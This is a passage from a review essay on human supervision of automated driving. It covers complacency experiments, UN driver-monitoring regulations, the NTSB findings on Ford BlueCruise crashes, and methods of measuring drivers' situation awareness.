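Manzey and colleagues compared several levels of automation. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule, in which valves leaked or jammed and sensors failed. Some students diagnosed and managed every fault by hand. Others had an aid that gave a diagnosis, one that also listed the necessary actions, or one that carried out those actions once the student had confirmed them. All three aids improved performance and reduced workload, but students who had used the most automated aid had problems when they returned to manual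 work. Students with each of the three aids sometimes failed to check the diagnosis, so leaving more of the work to people did not eliminate complacency.

In a similar simulation in 2002, Lorenz and colleagues found the opposite effect on recovery. One of their aids acted automatically unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. When the aid failed completely, people who had used this version coped better than people who had to carry out the recommended actions themselves. The users of the automatic aid had spent more time checking its diagnosis, perhaps because they had fewer actions to perform. Manzey and colleagues point out that differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make this result hard to interpret.

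A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation helps with routine work but harms recovery when the automation fails. If this holds generally, making a driving system more capable could also make its driver less useful in an emergency.

The trade-off may not hold generally, since it did not appear when Jamieson and Skraaning studied professional operators in realistic control rooms. Several things could explain this. Professionals know their plant from years of work, while Manzey's students had no experience of the task before the study. A real control room also has many displays, alarms and procedures, so automating one function still leaves operators with plenty to do, whereas in a small laboratory simulation it can remove most of the job. And many industrial processes change slowly enough for operators to rebuild their understanding of the situation before they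 act.

The limits of the research could also explain the difference. Professional operators are hard to recruit, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. An experiment lasting a few hours cannot show how much skill people lose over several years. Today's operators may recover well because they learned to run the plant with less automation. If so, their success would be consistent with Bainbridge's worry about the next generation.

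Professional experience does not fully protect people from these errors, either. In a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, described by Manzey and colleagues, pilots used automated aids to deal with ice on the wings or tail. They made more correct decisions than unaided pilots when the aid was right, but fewer when it was wrong, even though they could feel how the aircraft was behaving. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended what to do than when it only identified the type of icing.

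Jamieson and Skraaning's results are a good reason not to assume that more automation always makes recovery harder. They are less reassuring about cars, where automation does most of the driving and a failure leaves far less time to recover.

### Where drivers look when the car is driving

Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, tracked the eyes of 34 people in a simulator built around a real Peugeot 308. The simulated car had conditional automation (Level 3), so it drove itself through countryside, roadworks and traffic jams but several times prompted the driver to take over. A tablet beside the driver showed what the car had detected and gave instructions. Participants had no film or game to occupy them.

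The share of time participants spent looking at the tablet was about 1.6 times as large when the car drove itself as when they drove manually, and the share spent looking at the speedometer was about a third as large. The share spent looking through the windscreen did not differ significantly. This is better than would be expected on the pessimistic view, although the measure counted scenery as well as the road. Participants also knew they were wearing eye-tracking glasses, and they had used the system only briefly.

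An earlier study by Pipkorn and colleagues (2024), which Cai and colleagues cite, had a more worrying result. The drivers, who had other tasks to do, directed 41.2% of their gaze at the road during automated driving, compared with 75.4% when they drove themselves. The two studies used different methods, but together their results fit the complacency experiments, in which people monitored well until something else needed their attention.

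Cai and colleagues also found that the takeover itself drew people's eyes away from the road. During takeovers, participants spent about a third less of their time looking through the windscreen than they had while the car was driving, and more than five times as much looking at the tablet, probably because the instructions were on it. A designer might be able to fix this by putting the instructions somewhere else, so the finding is weak evidence of a permanent human limitation. Keeping drivers' eyes on the road would not prevent every crash, however, since some drivers have crashed while looking straight ahead.

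### Leaving out the standby driver

Some developers decided to skip systems that need a standby driver. Google's self-driving car project, later Waymo, is the best-known example. It gave up on a system that would share motorway driving with a person and set out to build cars that would never need a passenger to take over.

Bainbridge's paper supports leaving out the human for some machines. It recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. A car can often stop safely at the side of the road, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air, so designers who remove the pilot must build a machine that can keep flying and land after almost any failure. Leaving out the human is therefore much easier to justify for cars than for airliners.

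Even for cars, the choice has a drawback. A system that can handle every failure within its operating area is harder to build than one that can call on a driver, and until it is ready, people will go on driving themselves and crashing. If supervised automation is already safer than unaided driving, waiting for full automation could lead to more deaths. The monitoring experiments cannot settle whether it is safer, because they measure how well people catch failures, not how often a particular car fails.

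Driverless cars also still need people to maintain them, decide where they may operate and help when one gets stuck. Bainbridge's warning about leftover tasks applies to those people too, although they do not have to grab a steering wheel within seconds. Bainbridge thought that failures that develop that quickly required a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the system.

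## The case for supervision under enforced conditions

Many regulators and accident investigators accept that people are poor at watching reliable machines, but still permit systems that need a supervising driver. They argue that a driver can be a reasonable safeguard if the system checks that the driver is paying attention, gives them time to take over, works only in suitable conditions and stops the car if they don't respond.

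Two UN regulations put this view into practice, one for conditional automation (Level 3) and one for partial automation (Level 2). In countries that apply them, a carmaker must meet the relevant regulation before selling a model with such a system. The United States has no federal equivalent for Level 2.

### Level 3: the car drives until someone answers

UN Regulation No. 157 lets the driver look away, so UNECE requires the car to do all the driving and to check that the driver could take over. The system can switch on only if the driver is belted in and available, the car's self-checks have found no relevant fault, and its data recorder is working. It can operate at up to 130 km/h, on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. If any of these conditions lapses during the drive, the car must normally prompt the driver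 at once to take over.

While the system is on, the car must have detected at least two different signs that the driver is available, such as a blink and a head movement, in the previous 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond suitably within 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request.

The request combines a visual signal with a sound or a vibration. The car also cuts off any film or game on its built-in screens, although the driver's phone stays on. A stronger warning follows within four seconds and must include a vibration. The car may slow down in the meantime.

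Gripping the wheel ends the takeover request only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors. Drivers can also take over by steering firmly, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. These rules offer some protection against a driver who grabs the wheel by reflex before understanding the situation.

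If the driver does nothing, the automatic stop can begin after the ten-second minimum, which may be too short for some drivers. The car switches on its hazard lights and is designed to slow at no more than 4 metres per second squared, which is below the level that UNECE counts as an emergency manoeuvre. The driver can still take over during the stop. Once the car is stationary, the system switches off, and the driver cannot use it again until they restart the engine.

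Suppose a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h and the car uses all the time the regulation allows for its checks. Thirty seconds pass before the car classifies the driver as unavailable, 15 more before it issues a takeover request and another 10 before it can begin to stop. By then it has travelled almost 2 km with nobody supervising it. Braking to a standstill takes another nine seconds and about 160 metres.

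UNECE can tolerate this because the car must be able to operate without the driver's help in the meantime. In particular, it must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which the system operates. Ford's cruise control was not designed to do that at the speed of the San Antonio crash. After a severe failure, however, the car may begin stopping immediately, and UNECE acknowledges that it may no longer meet the regulation's other requirements. A driver who has been watching a film might then have to help with very little notice.

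### Level 2: timed warnings for eyes and hands

UN Regulation No. 171 covers systems that the driver must supervise at all times. In its introduction, UNECE shares the critics' worry about overreliance, because drivers are likely to trust a better system more and may watch less closely. The regulation therefore requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and where the driver is looking.

The original text, which took effect in September 2024, sets these deadlines at speeds above 10 km/h:

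| What the car must do | Latest time after the driver looks away | Latest time after the driver lets go of the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Give a first warning | 5 seconds | 5 seconds, or 10 if the driver is watching the road |
| Strengthen it with a sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 15 or 20 seconds |
| Tell the driver to take control immediately | 13 seconds | No separate deadline |
| Begin an automatic stop | 18 seconds | 25 or 30 seconds |

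These are maximum times, and a carmaker can set shorter ones. At 75 mph, a car covers about 170 metres in the five seconds a driver can look away before the first warning, and about 600 metres before the automatic stop begins. A Level 2 car, unlike a Level 3 car, is not required to handle whatever appears in that distance, so a driver who looks away at the wrong moment can hit a stopped car before the first warning.

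Drivers can also satisfy the gaze check without seeing much. The car may count a driver as attentive again after a 200-millisecond look at the road, if that is long enough for the situation. UNECE recognises that drivers might alternate between a screen and very short looks at the road, and requires carmakers to have a strategy for detecting this. It suggests requiring a longer look before the timer resets, or warning the driver immediately, but leaves the choice to the carmaker.

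The lock-out rule is lenient. Carmakers must prevent the driver from reactivating the system after prolonged inattention, at the latest when the car begins a second automatic stop. The block lasts until the next engine start. A driver who ignores the early warnings but always responds just before the stop may therefore never be locked out, unless the carmaker has set a stricter rule. At Level 3, where the driver is allowed to look away, a single completed stop locks the driver out.

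An amended version of Regulation 171 has been binding since 26 September 2025, according to a United Nations (2025) notice. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes two main additions: some systems may now omit the hands-on request, and some may begin manoeuvres themselves. The Spanish text in the BOE, Spain's official gazette, allows a car to begin a manoeuvre itself only on a motorway and only while it is still checking for hands on the wheel, so a car may not use both additions at once.

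The amended version also requires the most capable systems to try to respond to roadworks, lane closures and toll stations on motorways, for example by warning the driver. This matters because the Ford in the Philadelphia crash was travelling at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, with its hands-free system engaged.

### Where the car comes to rest

An automatic stop can create a hazard. The Honda in San Antonio was standing in the centre lane of a motorway when the Ford hit it, and a car that stops in its lane because its driver has fallen asleep poses the same danger to the traffic behind it.

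Both regulations address this, but neither guarantees a stop off the road. Under Regulation 157, a system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the stop, and the car must choose the lowest-risk place it can reach in the circumstances, which may still be its own lane. Under Regulation 171, Level 2 cars that can propose or begin lane changes must be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane on a motorway if it is safe to do so. The amended version adds that every system should be designed to choose a suitable stopping area within its capabilities, so simpler systems may be able to do little more than stop where they are.

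Stopping in a live lane is usually better than continuing at speed with a Level 2 system and an unconscious driver. But it is a last resort, and a system that often had to do it would be dangerous even if every stop went as planned.

### The gaps that American investigators found

The NTSB takes much the same view as UNECE, although the United States has no binding rules on how Level 2 systems must supervise drivers. In its report on the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), the NTSB blames both drivers' overreliance on the automation, along with distraction and, in Philadelphia, alcohol. It also criticises Ford and the federal government for what they allowed the drivers to do.

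Ford's camera system reset its distraction timer whenever the driver glanced briefly at the road. Drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking and still use BlueCruise, and could set the cruise control up to 20 mph above the speed limit. The NTSB attributes the braking and speed gaps to the lack of federal performance standards.

The board made six new recommendations, most of which have some counterpart in the UN rules:

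| Addressee | What the NTSB asked for | Nearest UN rule |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | Guidelines on known system limits, driver engagement, misuse, safety features that work together, and maximum speeds that match what a system can do | Carmakers must document a Level 2 system's limits and justify any that it cannot detect |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator | A requirement that cars automatically notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes | Carmakers must monitor their Level 2 systems in service |
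| NHTSA | A requirement that Level 2 cars record when the system was on, what alerts it gave and what faults it had | Level 3 cars must have a working data recorder |
| NHTSA | A requirement for driver monitoring that can minimise disengagement, complacency and misuse | Level 2 cars must monitor eyes and hands, with timed warnings |
| Ford | Monitoring that adds up short distractions, tells the road from a phone held in front of it, and warns sooner | Carmakers need a strategy for repeated short looks away, but the gaze test concerns direction only |
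| Ford | BlueCruise that works only with emergency braking on, and tighter limits on speeding | Assistance can start only if the car's other safety systems are working, and drivers cannot set a standing margin above the speed limit |

The NTSB cannot impose any of this. It investigates accidents and makes recommendations, while NHTSA writes the binding safety standards.

Some of these measures would probably have helped more than others in the two crashes. The NTSB found that Ford's emergency braking probably could not handle a stationary car at night and at motorway speed, so keeping it on might not have saved the driver of the Honda. A newer federal standard for emergency braking covers such situations. In Philadelphia, a lower speed would have given both the warning system and the brakes a better chance of working.

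The most useful proposal may be to tie a system's maximum speed to its abilities. Ford sold a car that would steer itself hands-free at 75 mph, even though its cruise control was designed not to slow for stationary vehicles at that speed. A speed cap could have removed that mismatch without requiring the car to judge the driver's state of mind. But it would not have made the braking reliable below the cap, and drivers might have switched the system off to go faster.

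The NTSB also repeated an earlier request that NHTSA require new cars to detect alcohol impairment and prevent or limit driving. NHTSA had already missed the legal deadline for a final rule on this technology. A gaze timer is a poor substitute because a drunk driver can still look straight ahead.

In the United States, NHTSA already requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, complains in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that the EU has no central agency to do the same. But NHTSA's database probably misses some crashes. The NTSB found that Ford's cars did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment, so the company could be slow to learn that it had something to report.

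### The burden on attentive drivers

People who want the driver to stay in charge can object that these rules treat every driver as if they might not be paying attention. Under the original Regulation 171, someone who watches the road carefully with both hands in their lap still gets a warning within ten seconds. The warning does not help that driver see anything, and repeated warnings may lead drivers to ignore later ones.

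Carmakers sought relief from this rule before it took effect. In March 2024, OICA and CLEPA, which represent vehicle manufacturers and European parts suppliers, proposed letting cars withhold hands-on requests, as GlobalAutoRegs' *DCAS* (2024) records. The amended regulation allows this for some systems. CLEPA still welcomed the regulation as keeping the driver fully responsible.

Regulators have thus accepted part of the objection, but not the claim that attentive drivers can do without monitoring. A driver's attention may change as trust in the system grows. ETSC's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites two studies that support this concern. Dunn and colleagues found that drivers with experience of assisted driving were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the system on as when driving manually. Reagan and colleagues found that drivers became more likely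 to disengage the longer they had used such systems. A driver who is attentive in the first week may therefore still need monitoring later.

These studies show why a car might need to monitor its driver, but they don't show that warnings solve the problem. The gaze check, at least, is only a modest burden on attentive drivers, who should seldom trigger it if they keep looking at the road.

### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

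Sceptics object that a driver can pass the regulations' gaze check by facing forward with open eyes while thinking about something else. ETSC argues that such a driver lacks the situation awareness needed to prevent a crash. It also objects that the driver remains fully responsible in law for whatever the car does, even while doing less of the driving.

UNECE acknowledges that cameras cannot directly detect a wandering mind, and that neither the regulation nor the authority that approves a car can guarantee that drivers read and understand the instructions. To help with the second problem, the amended Regulation 171 requires cars that begin manoeuvres themselves to ask the driver, at least once a month and while parked, to confirm having read and understood the information about the system. A car that can tell its users apart may instead ask each of them every three months. This check is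 weak because drivers can confirm without having read the information, just as people accept website terms without reading them.

The better reply is that the regulation requires other safeguards besides the gaze check. Level 2 cars must have automatic emergency braking, and carmakers must design the system so that a driver has time to correct its actions, including those that follow a failure. Carmakers must also look for other signs of disengagement, such as drowsiness, if a driver has given no input for a long time. These measures reduce the harm from inattention. But a daydreaming driver who is awake and facing forward may receive no warning, in which case the automatic stop will not begin. If the system then fails to detect a stopped car, the protections for an unresponsive driver will not help.

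This objection has less force at Level 3, where the driver is allowed to daydream and the car needs evidence of attention only when the driver takes over. Understanding matters at that moment too, and a driver who looks at the road for a second may pass the check without grasping why the car requested a takeover. Until then, however, the car should be able to keep everyone safe whether or not the driver understands the situation.

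Further rule changes could let Level 2 systems do more of the driving and leave drivers with less to do. In January 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles adopted a draft that, according to ETSC, would let cars begin manoeuvres hands-free on motorways, and on all types of road with the driver's hands on the wheel. It sent the draft to a vote in June. UN vehicle rules become binding only after a six-month period for objections, so even if the vote succeeded, the changes could not have taken effect by early December 2026.

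Some governments had doubts about the draft. According to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), Norway welcomed its improvements to driver monitoring but warned that the new features might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China, which was developing its own national standard, asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway raised a similar question.

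The chair of the task force that drafted the changes replied that each new version added uses for the technology and was not meant to correct safety problems in the previous one. The working party's chair said that the regulation was expected to improve safety, and that the group would welcome data from any delegation. Neither chair provided the evidence China had asked for. The original regulation had been in force for only 16 months, so good crash data may not have existed yet, which is also a reason to be cautious about expanding what these systems are allowed to do.

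## Measuring whether a supervisor is aware of a developing risk

The gaze checks in the UN rules show at most where a driver is looking. Situation awareness also includes understanding and anticipation, which researchers usually have to measure by asking the person, mostly in simulators.

### Asking the supervisor

In a simulator study, a driver might be supervising a car that steers itself when a stationary vehicle comes into view in the lane ahead. The researcher then wants to know how much of this the driver has grasped.

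One way to measure awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which a researcher freezes the simulation without warning and asks the driver, "Was the vehicle ahead of you moving or stationary?" Further questions test understanding, such as whether the driver's own car was slowing down, and anticipation, such as how soon it would have hit the vehicle. The researcher compares the answers with those of experts who know the whole situation, so a driver who is confident but wrong gets no credit.

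SAGAT interrupts the task by freezing the simulation, which researchers cannot do with real traffic. A question about the vehicle ahead may also make the driver watch that vehicle more closely once the simulation restarts. The method misses whatever happens between freezes, and researchers have to analyse each task in detail before they can write good questions for it.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the simulation keeps running and the displays stay in view while the researcher asks one question at a time, such as "Is the gap to the vehicle ahead closing?", and records the answer and the response time. A driver who already knows the answer can reply faster than one who has to look for it. However, the question itself can alert the driver to the hazard. Drivers may also postpone a question until they are ready, so SPAM can miss the busiest moments, when awareness is most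 likely to suffer.

With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate themselves after the task. A typical question is "How well did you understand the traffic situation, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely)?" The short version combines three ratings:

SART score = understanding + (attention available − attention demanded).

SART takes little effort to administer and does not interrupt the task, but people cannot report what they failed to notice, so a driver who misses a hazard can score much higher than one who sees it. The score is understanding plus available attention, minus demand. Suppose, with invented ratings, that one driver never saw a stationary vehicle and found the drive easy. This driver gives 6 for understanding, 6 for available attention and 2 for demand, for a score of 10. Another driver saw the vehicle, struggled to avoid it and gives 5, 5 and 6, for a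 score of 4.

Endsley, who devised SAGAT, compared it with SPAM in a 2021 meta-analysis. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a synthesis of 14 reviews of such methods, reports the main results:

| Result | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Studies in which the method detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted | 85.5% | 64% |
| Studies in which the method had a negative effect on performance or workload | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |

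The SAGAT detection rate comes from 152 studies, and it rose to 94% in the 64 that used the method as intended, with freezes during the task and enough participants. Stopping the task, as SAGAT does, seems to do less harm than asking questions while it continues, as SPAM does, perhaps because answering questions adds a second task while people are still busy with the first. Scores from both methods predicted performance.

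These figures probably overstate how well both methods work, because journals are less likely to publish studies that find nothing. Endsley was also assessing SAGAT, her own invention. The figures could also understate a method's performance, since a method that correctly found no difference would count as a failure if theory had wrongly predicted one. The evidence that SAGAT gives consistent results is weak. In one study of nursing students, its internal consistency, which measures how well the questions agree with one another, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, and researchers usually look for at least 0.7.

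Self-ratings did worse. Most studies found no significant correlation between SART and methods that test people's knowledge, and SART scores tended to rise with confidence. People who have just done well may also rate their awareness more highly. *Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends SAGAT as the best current practice. A carmaker could use SAGAT to test a new warning or display before putting it on sale, but not to monitor customers on the road, because the method requires pausing the task to ask questions.

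### What a camera can measure

Cars have to infer awareness from behaviour, mainly from the driver's eyes. The software uses the position of the eyes and head to estimate where the driver is looking, then assigns that direction to a zone. In the Fords that the NTSB investigated, the zones included the windscreen, the instruments, the upper and lower parts of the centre console, the front side windows and the footwells. The software counted only the windscreen as attentive, so it classed drivers as looking away while they checked the next lane through a side window.

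The length of each glance matters because a driver sees little of the road while reading a screen. The US road safety regulator's guidelines for in-car devices recommend that a single glance away from the road last no more than two seconds, in which a car at 75 mph covers 67 metres. Several shorter glances can be just as dangerous if the driver hardly looks up between them, so some systems also add up the time spent looking away over a longer period.

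A common measure of sleepiness, known as PERCLOS, is the share of a given period during which the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupil. Ford did not design its camera system to detect drowsiness. A separate feature was designed to detect it from the driver's steering, but this worked only when the driver was steering. Neither feature was therefore designed to detect a sleepy driver during hands-free driving, when boredom makes sleepiness more likely.

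Gaze is an imperfect guide to awareness even when the camera measures it well. *Measuring Situation Awareness* describes ten studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant of it, and only four found a significant correlation. Eye tracking mainly captures perception, and its readings also change with workload, emotion and lighting. But where eye movements did not match these direct measures, they were still associated with performance, and more strongly than the direct measures were. Gaze may therefore help predict how well someone will perform even when it does not show what they know.

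### A timer that a glance can reset

Ford's system gave its first alert after the driver had looked away from the road continuously for more than five seconds. Looking forward for at least 0.2 seconds normally reset the timer.

Consider a driver who reads a screen for 2.5 seconds, looks at the road for 0.3 seconds and then repeats the pattern. The table compares Ford's timer with a count that keeps adding up the time off the road:

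| Time (seconds) | Driver looks at | Ford's timer at the end | Accumulated time off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.5 | Screen | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2.5 to 2.8 | Road | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2.8 to 5.3 | Screen | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 5.3 to 5.6 | Road | 0 | 5.0 |
| 5.6 to 8.1 | Screen | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 8.1 to 8.4 | Road | 0 | 7.5 |
| 8.4 to 10.9 | Screen | 2.5 | 10.0 |

If a driver looks away for no more than 2.5 seconds at a time, Ford's timer never reaches its five-second limit, so the driver could continue for an hour without an alert. Lowering the limit to three seconds would not change this. Under the five-second limit, a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds at a time and see the road for only about 6% of the journey, still without an alert.

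If the limit were a total of ten seconds looking away from the road in any 30, the driver in the table would reach it after 10.9 seconds. At 75 mph, the car would by then have travelled about 365 metres, and the driver would have watched the road for less than one second in total. An accumulated limit can therefore help stop a bad habit, but it may come too late for a hazard that appears in the first few seconds.

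An alert based on a count of time spent looking away works only if a brief look at the road cannot clear the count. Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, requires a two-second look at the road for a reset, which is much stricter than Ford's 0.2 seconds. But if one two-second look clears the whole count, a driver could still alternate 2.9 seconds on a screen with two seconds on the road, and spend 59% of the time looking away without an alert.

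The driver in the San Antonio crash followed a similar pattern. In the last five seconds he looked at the console three times, for between 1 and 1.6 seconds each, so no look exceeded the two-second guideline. He looked at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds each and one second in total, and each of these glances reset the timer.

He had also received alerts for longer looks away 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The estimate is rough because the first of the longer looks must have begun more than 30 seconds before impact, and the camera system kept detailed gaze data only for the last five seconds. Still, two looks of at least five seconds each would have reached a ten-second limit by the second alert, unless he had watched the road for two seconds in between.

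An accumulated count might have led to a stronger response than Ford's timer, which restarted from zero. It is less clear whether another warning would have saved the Honda's driver, because the Ford's driver was looking at the console again within seconds of an audible warning.

### A phone in the line of sight

In the Philadelphia crash, the camera system classified the driver as looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. Its only saved image, from two seconds before impact, showed the driver facing forward with both eyes open, but also holding a rectangular object, partly out of view, at the top of the steering wheel.

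In November 2024, NTSB investigators tested whether the camera would have detected a phone there. At a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan, they put a stand-in driver in a stationary car of the same model. They adjusted the steering column until the camera's view matched the saved image, then positioned the stand-in's face, forearms and hands to match the driver's. The stand-in held a six-by-three-inch phone so that only its bottom edge was visible to the camera.

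The investigators stuck markers low on the windscreen and just below it. They left a gap of at least 2.6 inches between each marker and the edge of the windscreen zone, because the camera could misjudge the direction of gaze by up to 4.1 degrees. The stand-in looked at each target in turn and said "done", and the investigators noted the zone that the system had chosen:

| Where the driver looked | No phone | Phone held upright | Phone held sideways |
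|---|---|---|---|
| The phone, or the top of the wheel if there was no phone | Instruments | Windscreen | Windscreen |
| Low on the windscreen, left and right | Windscreen | Windscreen | Windscreen |
| Just below the windscreen, right | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments |
| Just below the windscreen, left | Instruments | Instruments | Switched between the two |

The gaze-tracking system was mostly accurate about direction, with one ambiguous result when the driver had to move his head a long way to see past the phone. But it recorded only direction, so it could not distinguish a glance at a phone half a metre away from a glance at a car 200 metres away in the same direction. More precise gaze tracking would not solve this problem. The camera sat on top of the steering column, facing the driver, so it could not see what was between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. A camera mounted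 elsewhere might see the phone.

The test used only one driver, who was three inches taller than the woman in the crash. It shows that she could have been reading her phone without triggering an alert, but does not prove that she was. It also shows that five seconds of "windscreen" in a car's records are weak evidence that a driver was watching the road.

### How Euro NCAP and the IIHS test monitoring

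Two organisations outside government publish tests that require stricter driver monitoring than Ford's system provided. Euro NCAP requires monitoring based on eye or head tracking for its top safety ratings. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, rates the safeguards in partial automation. Carmakers can sell cars in the United States without passing either test.

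The NTSB summarises Euro NCAP's requirements, in a version from October 2025, and the IIHS's, from March 2024:

| What the tests examine | Euro NCAP | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Looking away | Alert after a single look of more than 3 seconds, and detection of 10 seconds of looks away within 30 | Accuracy of eye and head tracking |
| Phone use | Detection of a phone held in certain positions, including high on either side of the wheel | Response to a driver holding a phone-sized object |
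| Cheating | Not mentioned in the summary | Resistance to tricks such as hanging a weight on the wheel |

Ford's system would have missed the driver in the worked example, but the Euro NCAP limits would have caught them. Euro NCAP's phone test may be less effective against what happened in Philadelphia, because a system could learn to recognise a phone on either side of the wheel and still miss one straight ahead. The test positions that the NTSB describes run from 9 to 11 o'clock and from 1 to 3 o'clock on the wheel, just below the driver's view through the windscreen. The stand-in held the phone at the top of the wheel, within that view.

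The IIHS test for cheating covers a different risk. A driver who hangs a weight on the wheel has decided not to supervise, so the car has to detect deception as well as distraction. Ratings also depend on what an organisation chooses to measure. The IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports have rated some of the same vehicles differently.

Both organisations test whether the car detects visible signs of inattention, so a car can do well in their tests and still fail to detect that a driver is daydreaming. The UN rules have the same limitation.

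### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested what happens when the driver is looking in the right place. They worked for Volvo Cars and recruited 106 of its employees, none of whom worked on driving automation. Each supervised a Volvo XC90 on a test track as it followed another car at about 70 km/h. For 30 minutes the automation steered and kept its distance very reliably, apart from one deliberate drift out of lane in the second experiment. Then the car in front swerved, revealing an obstacle about three seconds ahead, either a full rubbish bag or an inflatable dummy of a stationary car.

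| Experiment | Drivers | Preparation and reminders | Result at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Brief instruction to supervise, no reminders | The car braked by itself, and 6 drivers steered |
| 2 | 16 | A two-page manual on the car's limits, and reminders to watch the road | 5 drivers crashed |
| 3 | 60 | Training about a week earlier on what the car would not avoid, and reminders to watch the road, with half also reminded to hold the wheel | 16 drivers crashed |

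In the first experiment, 11 of the 30 drivers looked away for more than eight seconds, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The reminders largely prevented this. In the second experiment, nobody looked away for more than eight seconds, and the five drivers who crashed were looking at the path ahead throughout the last five seconds.

Across the second and third experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. Most of the drivers who crashed in the second experiment said they had trusted the car to deal with the bag. One had been about to steer, but expected the car to do it. On a scale of 1 to 7, those five rated their trust in the car's ability to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.5 for the drivers who avoided the bag. But they gave these ratings after the event, so some may have been explaining their own inaction.

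Drivers did not reliably learn to intervene after a failure earlier in the drive. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 drivers let it happen. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 still relied on the car to deal with the bag.

These drivers had their eyes on the obstacle but lacked an accurate idea of what the car would do. A gaze camera would have classified all 21 as attentive, so having eyes on the road does not prove awareness. A camera is better at showing that a driver is unaware, because a driver who has been looking at a screen instead of the road cannot have seen a hazard that has just appeared there.

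The 28% figure does not estimate how often drivers would crash on public roads. The participants were on a closed test track with a safety driver in the car, and some said that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. The experiments also had no group that drove manually, so they do not show how many people would have hit the same obstacle without automation. Still, many drivers looked at the hazard and waited for the car to act, which is enough to show that gaze is not proof of awareness.

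The follow-up study *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* found that drivers responded in much the same way whether or not they had to keep their hands on the wheel. Only drivers with high trust in the automation crashed. However, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Hussain and colleagues in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel. Holding the wheel may save time for a driver who has already decided to act, but may not help one who expects the car to steer.

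Lee and colleagues also separated detecting a hazard from responding to it. They had 48 people drive through a simulated town by day and after dark, both manually and with a hands-off Level 2 system. Pedestrians approached the kerb and oncoming cars signalled to turn across the driver's path, but only half of these situations became dangerous. Drivers detected hazards earlier by day but did not respond significantly faster.

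When driving manually, most people acted before a possible hazard became a real one, but with the automation on they tended to wait until it had. Lee and colleagues had told them that the system could not detect hazards at all, so misplaced trust does not easily explain the delay. Some may have waited because intervening meant switching off a system they had been asked to keep on. A driver on a real road can also wait for this reason, and an eye tracker would show only that the driver had looked at a pedestrian.

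### Does awareness predict a good takeover?

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies from several fields, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. Because the association is only moderate, many people who are aware of the situation still perform badly, and some who are unaware perform adequately.

Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, examined which aspects of performance might benefit from awareness. In a simulator at Delft University of Technology, 57 people each took over control of a conditionally automated car nine times. Each takeover request came seven seconds before the car would have reached a collision ahead, and the driver had to change lanes to pass it. Traffic ranged from none to 20 vehicles per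 kilometre. Until the request, drivers did a memory task in which they watched a box move around a screen and pressed a button when it returned to an earlier position.

The team measured awareness with questions based on SART and with eye tracking. It also measured spare capacity, which is the difference between what drivers feel able to do and what the task demands of them:

spare capacity = task capability − task demand.

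Using 466 of the takeovers, the team trained statistical models to predict each driver's performance, first from characteristics such as age and experience, and then with awareness or spare capacity added. Drivers with higher awareness responded faster, especially in their reflex actions. Spare capacity had more influence on the quality of the takeover, including how safely the car moved and how satisfied the driver felt. This is plausible, because a driver can know exactly where the danger is and still make a poor lane change when there is too much to do at once.

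The measures of awareness and spare capacity overlap, because SART includes the difference between available and demanded attention, which closely resembles spare capacity. Drivers also answered the questions after each takeover, when they already knew how it had gone. A driver who had just avoided the collision smoothly might report high awareness, capability and satisfaction for that reason alone. The eye-tracking data avoid this problem, but gaze has its own weaknesses as a measure of awareness.

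Some researchers hope to learn from signals in the body what they cannot learn from the eyes. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) recorded heart rhythm, sweating and activity in the front of the brain while people drove a simulator with partly automated driving. Participants had to deal with either a moving pedestrian or the scene of a crash, while doing no other task, holding a conversation, or doing a memory task.

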